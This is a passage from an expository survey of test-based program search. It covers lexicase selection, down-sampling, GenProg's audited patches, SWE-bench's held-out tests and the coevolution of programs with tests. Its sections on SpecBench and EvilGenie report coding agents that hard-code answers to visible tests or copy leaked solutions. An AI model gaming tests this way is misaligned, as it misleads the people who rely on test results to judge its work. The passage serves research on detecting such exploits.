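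The remaining explanation was that down-sampling reduces *overfitting*, in which a program matches accidental features of its training tests. If so, down-sampling should have increased the share of programs passing all the training tests that also passed unseen ones. Across the 22 exercises where both methods produced passing programs, this share was higher with down-sampling on nine, lower on seven and equal on six, and none of the differences was significant. Helmuth and Spector conclude that down-sampling helps mainly because the search can examine more programs with the same amount of computation.

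Their data rule out a large, general effect, but they could easily have missed a moderate one. On the Median exercise, for example, the proportion rose from 57% to 69%, but with about 100 passing programs in each group, that difference isn't statistically significant.

*Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (Geiger, Briesch and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion on symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. Every method ran for 2,000 generations, so the down-sampled runs, which used 10% of the data at a time, had only a tenth as many evaluations. If down-sampling helped only by letting the search evaluate more candidates, it should not have helped here.

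In most settings, though, down-sampling reduced the *generalisation gap*, the error on unseen data minus the error on training data. The effect was strongest with tournament selection and on larger problems. One artificial data set had five input variables that affected the answer and up to 45 that did not. With only the first five, down-sampling made little difference to the gap and increased the error on unseen data. With 25 or 50 variables in total, it reduced both. The four real data sets showed a similar pattern, with no clear benefit on the two that had only five or six variables.

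The lower error on unseen data is stronger evidence than the smaller gap, because a formula that fits its training data badly also tends to have a small gap. The lower error suggests that down-sampling stopped the search from using irrelevant variables that happened to match the training data.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement:

| | Programming exercises | Symbolic regression |
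|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Exact | Exact or with added noise |
| Training tests | 25 to 300 | 70 to 168 |
| Selection method | Lexicase | ε-lexicase and tournament |
| Held equal between methods | Program executions | Generations |
| Measure of generalisation | Share of fully passing programs that also pass unseen tests | Error on unseen data minus error on training data |
| Effect of down-sampling | No significant change | Smaller gap, mainly on larger problems |

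Noise could be one cause, since a formula can reduce its training error by fitting random disturbances. It can't be the only cause, because irrelevant variables alone produced the effect in the experiment with 5 to 50 variables, which had no noise. The measures also differ, since Helmuth and Spector looked only at programs that had passed every training test, whereas the gap covers the best formula from every run, even if it was imperfect.

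The two findings are therefore compatible. Down-sampling allows a wider search in both regression and program writing, and in regression it also seems to limit overfitting. The evidence doesn't support expecting that second benefit in program writing, where Geiger and colleagues note that earlier studies found little or none of it.

### Choosing a more useful subset

A random subset may contain several tests that measure the same thing and leave out a rare one that matters. *Informed down-sampling* uses the population's results to choose tests that differ from one another. Periodically, the system runs a small sample of programs, typically 1% of the population, on all the tests. The distance between two tests is the number of sampled programs that solve one but not the other. If the same six of ten sampled programs solve both tests, the distance is zero and the second test adds little. The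 system starts the subset with a random test, then repeatedly adds the test farthest from those already chosen.

Boldi, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming*, compared random and informed subsets under several selection methods. They used 10 of 200 tests per generation and an equal number of program executions. These are the successes in 50 runs, with tournaments of 30 programs:

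| Exercise | Tournament: all tests | Random subset | Informed subset | Lexicase: all tests | Random subset | Informed subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count Odds | 1 | 31 | 34 | 11 | 10 | 49 |
| Fizz Buzz | 0 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 32 | 45 |
| Fuel Cost | 0 | 28 | 37 | 22 | 40 | 41 |
| Small or Large | 11 | 37 | 41 | 16 | 42 | 38 |
| Middle Character | 4 | 17 | 10 | 16 | 30 | 26 |
| Scrabble Score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

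Tournament selection with random subsets had 118 successes in total, compared with 71 for lexicase selection with all the tests, so down-sampling made more difference here than changing the selection method. Lexicase selection with informed subsets had the most successes, 201. Almost all of its advantage over random subsets came from Count Odds and Fizz Buzz, so whether informed subsets are worth the extra effort depends heavily on the problem.

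### The case for tournament selection

On symbolic regression, down-sampling may remove the advantage of lexicase selection. In the 2025 study, tournament selection was clearly worse than ε-lexicase on two of the three artificial problems when both used all the data. With down-sampling, the two performed about equally well, and tournament selection took around 40% less time. Down-sampling also made the tournament populations almost as varied as the ε-lexicase ones. Geiger and colleagues limit their conclusion to regression, which is consistent with the table above, where lexicase selection kept a large lead on Fizz Buzz whichever subsets the two methods used.

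The best method also depends on whether the comparison limits evaluations or computing time. Geiger, Sobania and Rothlauf (2024), in *A Performance Analysis of Lexicase-Based and Traditional Selection Methods in GP*, tested 18 combinations of selection and down-sampling on 26 regression problems. With equal numbers of evaluations, ε-lexicase selection with random subsets ranked first. After 24 hours, it tied for first with tournament selection on informed subsets. After one hour, the best method was a batch version of ε-lexicase, and after 15 minutes it was a batch version of tournament selection, both without down-sampling.

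The 2026 survey still recommends lexicase selection for problems with distinct parts that require different skills, and ε-lexicase for continuous errors. According to the survey, most studies test a new variant in one domain on a few benchmarks, which makes the variants hard to compare.

### What the benchmarks show about exploits

These studies mostly measure whether a search finds a solution, rather than whether it avoids false ones. On the algebra and multiplier problems, the tests covered every possible input, so no program could pass them all and still fail on another input. In the founding study, only the word count problem required solutions to pass withheld tests.

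Helmuth and Spector's figures on unseen tests are more informative, and they show that lexicase selection leaves test gaps open. On the exercise Small or Large, only 32% of the programs that passed all 100 training tests under ordinary lexicase selection also passed the unseen ones. Five other exercises had rates below 70%. Lexicase selection makes a failure on an existing test matter more, but a program that passes every existing test has nothing to fear from it. (Withheld tests can miss exploits too, so even these figures may be optimistic.)

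Down-sampling weakens the pressure from rare tests. If only one test in 100 exposes an exploit and each generation uses a random 10% of the tests, the exploit goes unpenalized in 90% of generations. The chance that the test is left out for ten generations in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A specialist whose only strength is that test can easily die out in the meantime. The survey reports that random down-sampling makes specialists less likely to be selected and can reduce success on some problems.

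Small subsets also let a lucky shortcut spread quickly. If exactly one program passes every test in the subset, lexicase selection eventually eliminates every other program, so that one becomes the parent of the entire next generation. In a population of 1,000, a tournament of seven would include it only about 0.7% of the time. The survey calls such takeovers *hyperselection* and cites evidence that they don't harm success on benchmarks, because lexicase selection rebuilds variety afterwards. On a benchmark, however, a program that passes nearly everything is usually close to a real solution, whereas lexicase selection would also let a candidate that had corrupted the scoring code take over.

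### One faulty test

The rule that protects specialists also protects programs that match a mistake in the answer key. Suppose there are *T* tests and one program does better than all the others on a particular test. A random shuffle puts that test first with probability 1/*T*. When it does, every other program drops out and this one becomes the parent. Lexicase selection therefore chooses it with probability at least

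1/*T*,

however badly it does on the other *T* − 1 tests. With 100 tests and 1,000 parents to choose, it can expect to be at least ten of them. In the four-program example, D would still have a one-in-four chance of becoming the parent if the expected answer to test 4 were wrong and D happened to reproduce the mistake.

Ten parents in 1,000 is a modest waste. The harm is greater if evolution produces a program that is correct on everything except the faulty input, where it gives the wrong answer listed in the key. This program passes all *T* tests, while a fully correct one passes *T* − 1. Lexicase selection will then never choose the correct program, because every shuffle includes the faulty test, which eliminates it. In tournament selection, the flawed program also beats the correct one when the two meet, but the correct one can still win any tournament that the flawed one isn't in.

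No study described here planted an exploit and measured how often each selection method removed it. The closest experiment concerns *outliers*, data points that don't fit the underlying pattern, and uses tournament selection rather than lexicase. In *ROIDS*, Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2026) took 100 points on a known curve and corrupted 5% of them with large random errors. Informed down-sampling, set to use 10% of the points, picked the corrupted ones far too often, and one extreme point was in almost every subset. Outliers produce unusual patterns of error, which the method is designed to select.

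The proposed remedy removes the 5% of points with the highest average error across the sampled programs before choosing the subset. This gave a lower error than ordinary informed down-sampling on more than 80% of the six real data sets. On the same data, random subsets had a better average rank than ordinary informed ones, 2.5 compared with 3. In the artificial problems, the share of points removed equalled the share corrupted, which a designer wouldn't normally know.

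This filter could backfire as a defence against exploits. Nearly every program fails a test whose expected answer is wrong, but the same is true of a sound test that exposes a flaw they all share. Once an exploit has spread through the population, the tests that reveal it will have some of the highest average errors, and the filter may remove them. Pagie and Mitchell's deceptive blocks worked because the search kept returning to strings that the dominant rules got wrong.

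Averaging results over small batches of tests may be a safer compromise. The survey mentions that batch lexicase selection coped better with errors in the data when researchers used it to evolve sets of classification rules. In a batch of ten tests, nine right answers dilute the effect of one wrong one, but averaging dilutes the effect of a rare sound test just as much.

### Contradictory objectives

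A faulty test is an extreme case of a wider problem, in which doing better on one criterion means doing worse on others. Design goals such as quality and cost usually conflict in this way, but ordinary test cases rarely do, because a correct program can pass them all.

Shahbandegan and Dolson (2024), in *On the robustness of lexicase selection to contradictory objectives*, studied conflict between objectives in a deliberately harsh model. A candidate is a list of numbers, each between 0 and a fixed limit. Its score on each objective is the number in that position minus all the others, so increasing any number raises one score and lowers all the rest. With three objectives, the candidate (5, 0, 0) scores 5, −5 and −5.

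Whether lexicase selection can make progress here depends on whether a specialist survives long enough for mutation to improve it. If each choice of parent picks the specialist with probability *p*, and the search chooses *S* parents per generation, the chance that it is chosen at least once in every one of *G* generations is

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*S*)^*G*,

assuming the rest of the population stays the same. Take 100 objectives with one specialist each, so that *p* is 1/100. With 100 parents per generation, a given specialist has about a 1% chance of lasting ten generations. With 1,000 parents, it has better than a 99% chance of lasting 100. Shahbandegan and Dolson found that both lexicase and ε-lexicase have a range of settings where they can't optimise contradictory objectives, but do well outside it. Lexicase selection was surprisingly robust given a large enough population, while ε-lexicase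 suffered more from the conflict.

A population large enough to keep every useful specialist will also keep a program that survives only by matching a faulty test, because the same arithmetic applies to both.

Even when lexicase selection succeeds on contradictory objectives, it finds only extremes, because it can select only candidates that are the best on at least one objective. Shahbandegan and Dolson give the example of choosing a car on quality and price, where lexicase selection would offer only the most expensive car or the lowest-quality one. This limits its use as a defence against omitted objectives. If Gagné's group had added thickness as a second criterion after seeing the 20-metre lens, lexicase selection would have favoured the sharpest and the thinnest designs and passed over a reasonably sharp lens of a practical size. A maximum thickness that every design must meet would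 have suited the problem better.

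## Held-out tests: what audits of accepted programs found

Whatever method it uses to select parents, an evolutionary search usually stops when a program passes every training test, but that program may still be wrong. On the Small or Large exercise, about two-thirds of the programs that passed all the training tests under lexicase selection failed unseen ones. Helmuth and Spector could measure this only because they had kept some tests out of the search.

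### Training, validation and final tests

Machine learning researchers usually divide their tests into three sets. *Training tests* produce the scores that guide the search. *Validation tests* help the designer choose between finished candidates, adjust settings or decide when to stop. *Final tests* measure the chosen candidate once, at the end.

The validation score can't also serve as the final measurement, because the highest of several scores is usually partly luck, as it is with noisy trials. A program can pass every final test and still have a rare flaw, and a perfect score means little unless the tests resemble the inputs the program will receive in use.

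A program fails a held-out test when its output differs from the answer key. The program may contain an exploit, but it may also contain an ordinary bug, or the key may be too strict. Somebody has to look at the program to find out which.

### How GenProg repairs a program

Research on automated program repair shows what can happen without held-out tests, because for years most evaluations judged a repair by the same tests that had guided the search. GenProg, the tool that produced the empty-list sorting routine, was the best-known example. Its input is a program with a bug and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. Its candidates are *patches*, which are sets of edits to the program. The search works as follows:

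1. Run the tests and note which statements execute during the failing ones. The bug is probably in or near one of these.
2. Create a population of random patches that delete code at those places or copy in code from elsewhere in the same program. GenProg never writes new statements, on the theory that the programmer probably got the same logic right somewhere else.
3. Apply each patch, run the tests and score the patch by a weighted count of the tests passed.
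4. Select, recombine and mutate the patches until one passes every test or time runs out.
5. Strip out any edits that the successful patch doesn't need.

In 2012, GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in C programs such as the PHP and Python interpreters, for about $8 each.

### What the accepted patches did

Three years later, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and two colleagues at MIT (2015) checked the published patches. They applied each patch, ran the original tests and compared the outputs with the correct ones. They called a patch *plausible* if it gave the right output on every test and *correct* if it removed the defect. They also checked patches from two related tools: RSRepair, which replaces evolution with random search, and AE, which has no random element.

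Of GenProg's 414 patches, 110 were plausible and 5 were correct. The next table counts defects instead of patches, because the tools often produced several patches for the same defect. Its last row is for Kali, a tool that Qi and colleagues built for comparison.

| Tool | Defects reported fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch | Plausible patches that amount to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
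| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 | All, by design |

A "deletion" here includes inserting a statement that makes a function or the whole program exit early. Qi and colleagues supply a test that exposes the error in each incorrect patch they analysed, so the verdicts depend little on opinion. They also found that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what a program did rather than bugs, so the benchmark was partly an odd test of repair.

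### Faults in the scoring scripts

The 304 implausible patches should not have passed, since they gave wrong outputs on the same tests that GenProg used. All of them came from two programs whose scoring relied on the *exit code*, a number that a program returns when it finishes and that is 0 for success by convention.

For PHP, the script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched interpreter, so a patch could change how the test script behaved as well as how the test cases behaved. GenProg also discarded the part of the result that records a crash, so a patch that crashed the interpreter or made it quit immediately with exit code 0 could pass. Qi and colleagues show one such patch in their conference slides, in which the main function does nothing except exit. Only 29 of the 196 PHP patches were plausible.

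The other program was libtiff, a set of tools for image files. Of its 78 test scripts, 73 checked only that the tool returned 0, without checking the image. This let through 137 implausible patches out of 155. The libtiff developers had apparently written these scripts for their own use. Such a crude check may be enough for a programmer trying to fix the bug, but an automatic search will accept any patch that passes it.

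These were evaluator faults, so new test inputs run through the same scripts would not have caught them. The 105 plausible but wrong patches passed because of gaps in the tests. Typically, one test triggered a bug in some feature and no other test used that feature, so deleting the feature removed the failure. One patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress any non-empty file. Another removed a faulty overflow check from libtiff, reopening a security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

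### Kali and the reruns

Because so many patches only deleted code, Qi and colleagues tested deletion alone with a tool called Kali. Kali can force a condition to be always true or always false, insert an early return, or delete a statement. It tries these edits in a fixed order, with fewer than 1,700 candidates for each defect it patched, and typically finds a patch within tens of minutes. It matched or beat all three earlier tools without using a population, mutation or crossover.

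The comparison of plausible patches is a little unfair to GenProg. Kali ran with corrected scripts, while GenProg had searched with the faulty ones and stopped at the first patch those scripts accepted, so it may have missed other plausible patches. But this probably doesn't explain why so few of its patches were correct. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the known bad patches, and reran every GenProg search that had produced an incorrect patch. The reruns yielded 13 new patches for two defects, and all 13 were wrong. With one more test for each of those defects, GenProg produced no patches.

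Better tests therefore removed the false successes but did not produce correct patches. One likely reason is that GenProg's edits could rarely express the right fix. SPR, a later tool with a wider range of edits, had correct patches in its search space for 20 of the 105 defects, and only three of those patches were also in GenProg's. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports a similar result for 224 bugs in Java programs, where automatically generated tests changed the patches but did not make incorrect ones correct.

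### A second, independent test suite

Members of GenProg's team took part in the reassessment. Westley Weimer gave the MIT group feedback on drafts of the audit, and Claire Le Goues, lead author of the 2012 study, co-wrote an experiment with held-out tests published the same year as the audit, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015). The experiment used 998 faulty versions of six short programs that students had written for an introductory course. Each assignment had two sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and a tool called KLEE generated most of the other, choosing inputs that together exercise every branch of the instructor's solution.

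GenProg searched with the instructor's tests, or a random portion of them, and found a patch for about 60% of the programs that failed at least one. The median patch passed 75% of the held-out generated tests. Most of the programs already worked on some inputs before repair, so Smith and colleagues also compared each program before and after to see whether the patches did harm. For most programs, GenProg tended to break more held-out tests than it fixed. For programs that already passed at least three-quarters of the tests used in the search, the average change was close to zero.

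Patches were better when the search had more tests, but the source of the tests mattered more. GenProg's results were much worse when it searched with the generated tests and the instructor's tests were held out, even though the generated tests covered every branch of the reference solution.

An assignment to return the median of three numbers shows why. Only one of its six generated tests had a second number smaller than the first. That test's inputs were 2, 0 and 1, so the right answer was the third number. One GenProg patch made the program return the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first, so for 6, 2 and 8 it returned 8 instead of 6. The patched program passed all six generated tests, one more than before, but only five of the instructor's seven, one fewer than before.

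The students had also worked towards the instructor's tests, and they saw only how many they passed. Their final programs also failed some of the generated tests, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between the students' fixes and GenProg's. Evidently, people can overfit to tests too. However, the programs were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the comparison is weak evidence about experienced programmers working on large systems.

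### Coding agents and SWE-bench

Language models have since largely replaced GenProg's random edits. A *coding agent* is a language model that can read and edit files and run programs. The best-known benchmark for such agents, SWE-bench, gives them real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. After an agent submits a patch, the benchmark runs tests that the projects' developers wrote for their own fix. The agent doesn't see these tests, so they are held out. *SWE-bench Verified* is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers screened for quality.

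Wrong patches pass these tests too, though far less often than they passed GenProg's. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes an early manual check of 251 patches from one agent, which found that 12.75% were incorrect but passed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They first ran each project's full set of tests, because the benchmark had run only the test files that the developers changed in their fix. They found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) broke something else.

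They then had a language model write tests that either the agent's patch or the developers' patch would fail, but not both. The model succeeded for 29.6% of the patches. A difference in behaviour isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't settle the other 51, often because the bug report didn't specify what should happen. They estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' success rates by around six percentage points. This estimate counts the unsettled patches as correct, so the true figure could be higher.

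Human reviewers reject many more. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that project maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to accept them. It mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had once accepted, and didn't tell the maintainers which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their standards were stricter or less consistent than the original reviewers', and METR adjusted its estimate for this.

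Many of those rejections were for poor code quality, which the tests didn't measure. Others were for failing to fix the problem or breaking other code. Unlike most human contributors, the agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025.

### When the held-out tests are wrong

Held-out tests can also reject good programs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers examined each task, and the review found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Many tests required details that were not in the bug report. In one case, the tests imported a function by the name the developers had given it, so any fix that used a different name failed. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the review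 covered tasks the model had struggled with, but the flawed tasks it found alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that as well and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Most of the faults it describes would make good solutions fail, but in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, human reviewers judged the main problem to be lax tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. An automated filter selected tasks for review based partly on failed attempts, so the audit may have missed other lax tests.

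### Held-out tests as detectors of cheating

Some researchers use the difference between visible and held-out scores to measure how much an agent exploits its tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a data-format parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time. The held-out tests combined those features, as real use would, and required nothing beyond the written specification.

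Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the held-out ones. One supposed compiler was a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests. For the agent Claude Code, the gap between visible and held-out scores was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search strategies tried. The gap tended to grow with the size of the program. It never exceeded 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 points on those with over 25,000. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the largest gaps grew.

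Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap", but ordinary bugs also contribute to it. If each feature of a program works 95% of the time in new situations, a test that combines five of them will pass only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), even without any exploit. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also notes that failing hidden tests after passing visible ones is not in itself evidence of cheating. In one of its experiments, a separate monitor also looks for signs such as answers copied from the visible tests.

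In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) checked how well held-out tests identify real cheating. They gave three coding agents 154 difficult programming problems in folders where the agents could read and edit the visible tests, and withheld up to ten tests per problem. On the 145 problems with a sound answer key, their reported percentages correspond to nine programs that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Two of these had hard-coded answers, three used shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts. Three other shortcut programs passed every held-out test.

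Language models that read the code did better. The best model made no known errors on these problems, although there were only 12 confirmed cases to find. Human reviewers also looked mainly at programs that at least one method had flagged, so they could have missed a cheat that no method detected.

The other nine problems had faulty answer keys, most of which accepted only one of several valid outputs. One agent, Codex, hard-coded answers on four of these nine and on one of the 145 sound problems. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the difference suggests that a faulty key can encourage exploits as well as hide them.

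### How held-out tests become training tests

Held-out tests lose their value when their results influence what the designer does next. Qi and colleagues saw a small example when they reran GenProg with the tests that had exposed the old patches included in the search. The 13 new patches passed all of these tests but were still wrong, which only tests from outside the search could show.

The same thing can happen even if nobody adds the held-out tests to the search. For example, a designer might have 100 programs that guess the answers to 100 held-out yes-or-no questions, and see only each program's score, not the questions. The designer reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50, which raises the average score to about 54, and then combines all the programs by majority vote. The vote adds up these small advantages, so the combined program gets about 79 of the 100 questions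 right on average, but it will still get only half of new questions right.

Few designers would do this on purpose, but every decision based on a held-out score has a little of the same effect. The simplest remedy is to keep a fresh set of tests for each important decision. In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed an alternative that needs fewer tests, the *reusable holdout*. A program controls the designer's access to the held-out tests and compares each candidate's score on them with its training score. If the two scores are close, the program reports only the training score, so the designer learns almost nothing new about the held-out tests. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it reports the held-out score with random noise added.

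With a threshold of about five points, the method reports 92% for a candidate that scores 92% in training and 90% on the held-out tests, but roughly 75% for one that scores 92% and 75%. Each result that reveals overfitting in this way uses up part of a fixed allowance, and when that runs out the designer needs new tests. The method can answer a great many queries if few of them reveal overfitting, but its guarantees require large test sets made up of independent samples from the conditions of use.

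Such filters don't help if the answers leak. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the developers' fix or exact wording from the task description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks, evidently because the training data had included them. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that some models had copied solutions to SWE-Bench Pro tasks from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

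### Shared scoring code and shared answers

A held-out test also gives little protection if it shares the training tests' code for running programs and checking results. If GenProg's developers had withheld half of the PHP tests and run them later through the same script, a patch that made PHP exit immediately would have passed those too. The MIT audit worked because it compared the outputs directly. *UTBoost* (2025) found similar weaknesses in a modern benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, where 26 tasks had too few tests and the code that reads the test results for every task contained errors.

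Test suites can also share an answer key. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, the instructor and KLEE produced their inputs independently, but both suites took their expected outputs from the instructor's solution. A mistake in that solution could have put the same wrong answer in both suites, and a program that reproduced it would have appeared to generalise.

Auditors can check whether a test is too strict by trying to write a good solution that it rejects. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) did this for 2,265 tasks in SWE-Gym, a collection similar to SWE-bench. When a test seemed too strict, AI agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the task description but differed from the developers' fix in the disputed detail, and ran the tests on it. In 810 of the confirmed cases, the tests rejected alternatives written by models from two companies. Running the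 code proves that the test rejects the fix, but a model still has to judge whether the fix is reasonable. The faults were harder to correct than to find, and most corrections added the missing requirement to the task description. Only 184 of 588 attempted corrections passed a second audit without giving away the solution.

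## Experiments that evolve programs and tests without a trusted answer key

Hillis's parasites could evolve freely because checking whether a list is in order is easy. For most software, a new test also needs a correct expected answer. A search for a tax program can easily generate a new income to test, but somebody then has to work out the tax. People can't do that for thousands of tests per generation, and a program that could do it would make the search unnecessary.

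### Formal specifications as answer keys

In *Coevolving Programs and Unit Tests from their Specification*, Arcuri and Yao (2007) avoided the problem by asking the designer for a *formal specification*, a logical statement of the conditions that a correct output must meet. For sorting, the output must be in ascending order and contain the same numbers as the input. A checker can reject the output 1, 4, 2, 3 because 4 comes before 2, without being able to sort the list itself. The requirement to keep the same numbers would have caught GenProg's routine that returned an empty list.

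Arcuri (2009), in *Automatic Software Generation and Improvement Through Search Based Techniques*, turns such a specification into scores by calculating each output's violation, which is how far it is from meeting the conditions. A correct output has a violation of 0. If two numbers should be equal but differ by 6, for example, the violation is 6 plus a constant. Programs score well for a low total violation over all the tests, with small penalties for length and run-time errors. Tests score well for causing a high total violation over all the programs.

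Arcuri gives an example of why the tests should change. The task is to classify three side lengths as not a triangle (0), scalene (1), isosceles (2) or equilateral (3), and the tests are (5, −2, 3), (4, 3, 6), (9, 9, 16) and (3, 3, 3). The formula *a* + *b* − *c* gives the right answer for all four.

The experiments covered seven small tasks, some of them in several versions that gave the programs a ready-made helper function. Each run evolved 5,000 programs for 200 generations. Arcuri compared 100 fresh random tests per generation with evolving tests, and with evolving tests split into groups, one for each way an output could break the specification. The table shows how many of 100 runs produced a correct program, judged by 10,000 separate tests and by reading the code:

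| Task | Random tests | Evolving tests | Evolving tests in groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest value in a list | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Check whether all values are equal | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Classify a triangle | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Swap two values in a list | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Put two values in order, with a swap helper | 0 | 18 | 91 |
| Sort a list | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sort a list, with a helper that orders two values | 97 | 97 | 86 |

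On the swap task, 85 of the 100 runs with random tests ended with a wrong program that passed every test in the final generation, compared with only one run with evolving tests.

Part of that difference comes from how Arcuri drew the random tests. The positions to swap were random whole numbers between −128 and 127, but the lists had at most 16 items. Every program passed a test if either position was outside the list. At most (16/256)², or 0.4%, of the random tests could therefore fail a program, so at least two-thirds of the generations had no such test. Random tests restricted to valid positions would have been a fairer comparison.

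Evolving tests also missed many faults. On the task of checking whether all values in a list are equal, 78 runs with ordinary evolving tests ended with a wrong program that passed all the current tests, compared with 34 for random tests. A program that always answers "no" is wrong only on lists whose values are all equal. Such lists are rare, and a nearly equal list scores no better as a test than any other list with unequal values, so selection cannot favour tests that are closer to exposing the fault.

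None of the three methods evolved a sorting program from scratch in any run. Arcuri attributes this to partial credit. A program that does nothing fully meets the condition that the output keep all the input numbers, and one that writes the same number everywhere fully meets the condition that the output be in order. The population usually settled on one or the other. Arcuri also concedes that writing a formal specification may be harder than writing the program.

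### When a language model supplies the answers

A language model can write both programs and tests from an ordinary description of the task, but the expected answer in each test is the model's guess. A trivial test lets wrong code pass. If the expected answer is wrong, correct code fails, and a system that repairs failing programs will change the code until it gives that wrong answer.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoEvo*, tested how well program repair works when it relies on tests written by the same language model that wrote the programs. They tried five published repair methods with four models on 80 recent problems from LeetCode programming contests, after removing the worked examples from the problem statements. In 18 of the 20 combinations, repair solved fewer problems than picking one of the model's programs at random. With Llama-3.1-70B, for instance, random picking solved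 32% of the problems and the method CodeCoT solved 19.5%.

Writing tests that are hard enough is a separate difficulty. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) asked models of that time for an input that would expose the fault in a given wrong program, but not for the expected answer. The best model succeeded 43.8% of the time. Two expert programmers averaged 93.3% on a sample of 20 problems. Broad sets of tests were much easier to write, and 20 inputs from the same model together caught 95.7% of the wrong programs.

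A large number of unreliable tests can still identify the correct program. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when. Let *u* be the share of tests that are valid, *β* the chance that a wrong program passes a valid test, and *γ* the chance that it passes an invalid one. Assume that a correct program passes every valid test and fails every invalid one. On average, the correct program then gains

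*μ* = *u*(1 − *β*) − (1 − *u*)*γ*

passes per test over the wrong one. If *μ* is above zero, the correct program is almost certain to come out ahead once there are enough tests. If *μ* is below zero, more tests make the result worse.

Wang and colleagues report a *β* of 36.5% and a *γ* of 9.1% for one model they trained to write tests. At those rates, *μ* is positive if more than about 12.5% of the tests are valid. This low threshold depends on wrong programs and invalid tests containing different mistakes. If the model misread the problem in the same way when writing both, the wrong programs could pass every invalid test. In that case *γ* would be 1, and more than 61% of the tests would have to be valid for *μ* to be positive.

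### Selecting tests by agreement

Li and colleagues' system, CoCoEvo, evolves programs and tests together without any trusted answers. It starts with ten programs. A language model produces new ones by combining two programs or rewriting one, and writes new tests after seeing the current tests and the best program.

CoCoEvo groups programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each program's score is the square root of its group's size multiplied by the number of tests it passes. Four programs that pass the same six tests score √4 × 6 = 12 each, while a lone program that passes nine tests scores 9. The grouping is meant to favour correct programs, because they should agree while wrong ones tend to be wrong in different ways.

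Each test has two scores. Its *confidence* is high if programs with high scores pass it, and its *discrimination* is highest when exactly half the programs pass it. CoCoEvo keeps the Pareto front of the two, then drops tests whose confidence is below average. Li and colleagues compared this rule with simpler ones, using the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B:

| How the search chose its tests | Problems solved |
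|---|---|
| Favoured tests that most programs fail | 37.0% |
| Favoured tests that most programs pass | 51.5% |
| Favoured high confidence | 51.5% |
| Used confidence and discrimination together | 55.75% |
| Kept the original tests without evolving them | 51.75% |

The rule in the first row resembles the one that worked for Hillis, but here it solved fewer problems than picking a program at random, which solved 44%. Tests with wrong expected answers make good parasites, and Li and colleagues found that such tests could take over the population.

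The benefit of evolving the tests is less certain. Only the combined rule did better than leaving the tests alone, and it led by just four percentage points, or about three problems out of 80, with a single model. The drop to 37% is about 12 problems, which is less likely to be due to chance.

Across the four models, CoCoEvo's solve rate was 7.25 to 14.5 percentage points higher than that of random picking. It has no defence against a mistake that most of the programs share, because the largest group is then wrong and CoCoEvo assigns more confidence to the tests that agree with it.

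### BACE: beliefs about programs and tests

Silva and Perera (2026) try to prevent this in *BACE* (Bayesian Anchored Co-Evolution) by using the one to three worked examples that programming problems usually include. BACE assigns every program and every test a *belief*, an estimated probability that it is correct, which starts at 0.2. Each time a program runs on a test, the result changes both beliefs.

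The size of the change depends on how often misleading passes occur. BACE assumes these chances of a pass:

| | Valid test | Broken test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 1 | *α* = 0.1 |
| Wrong program | *β* = 0.2 | *γ* = 0.25 |

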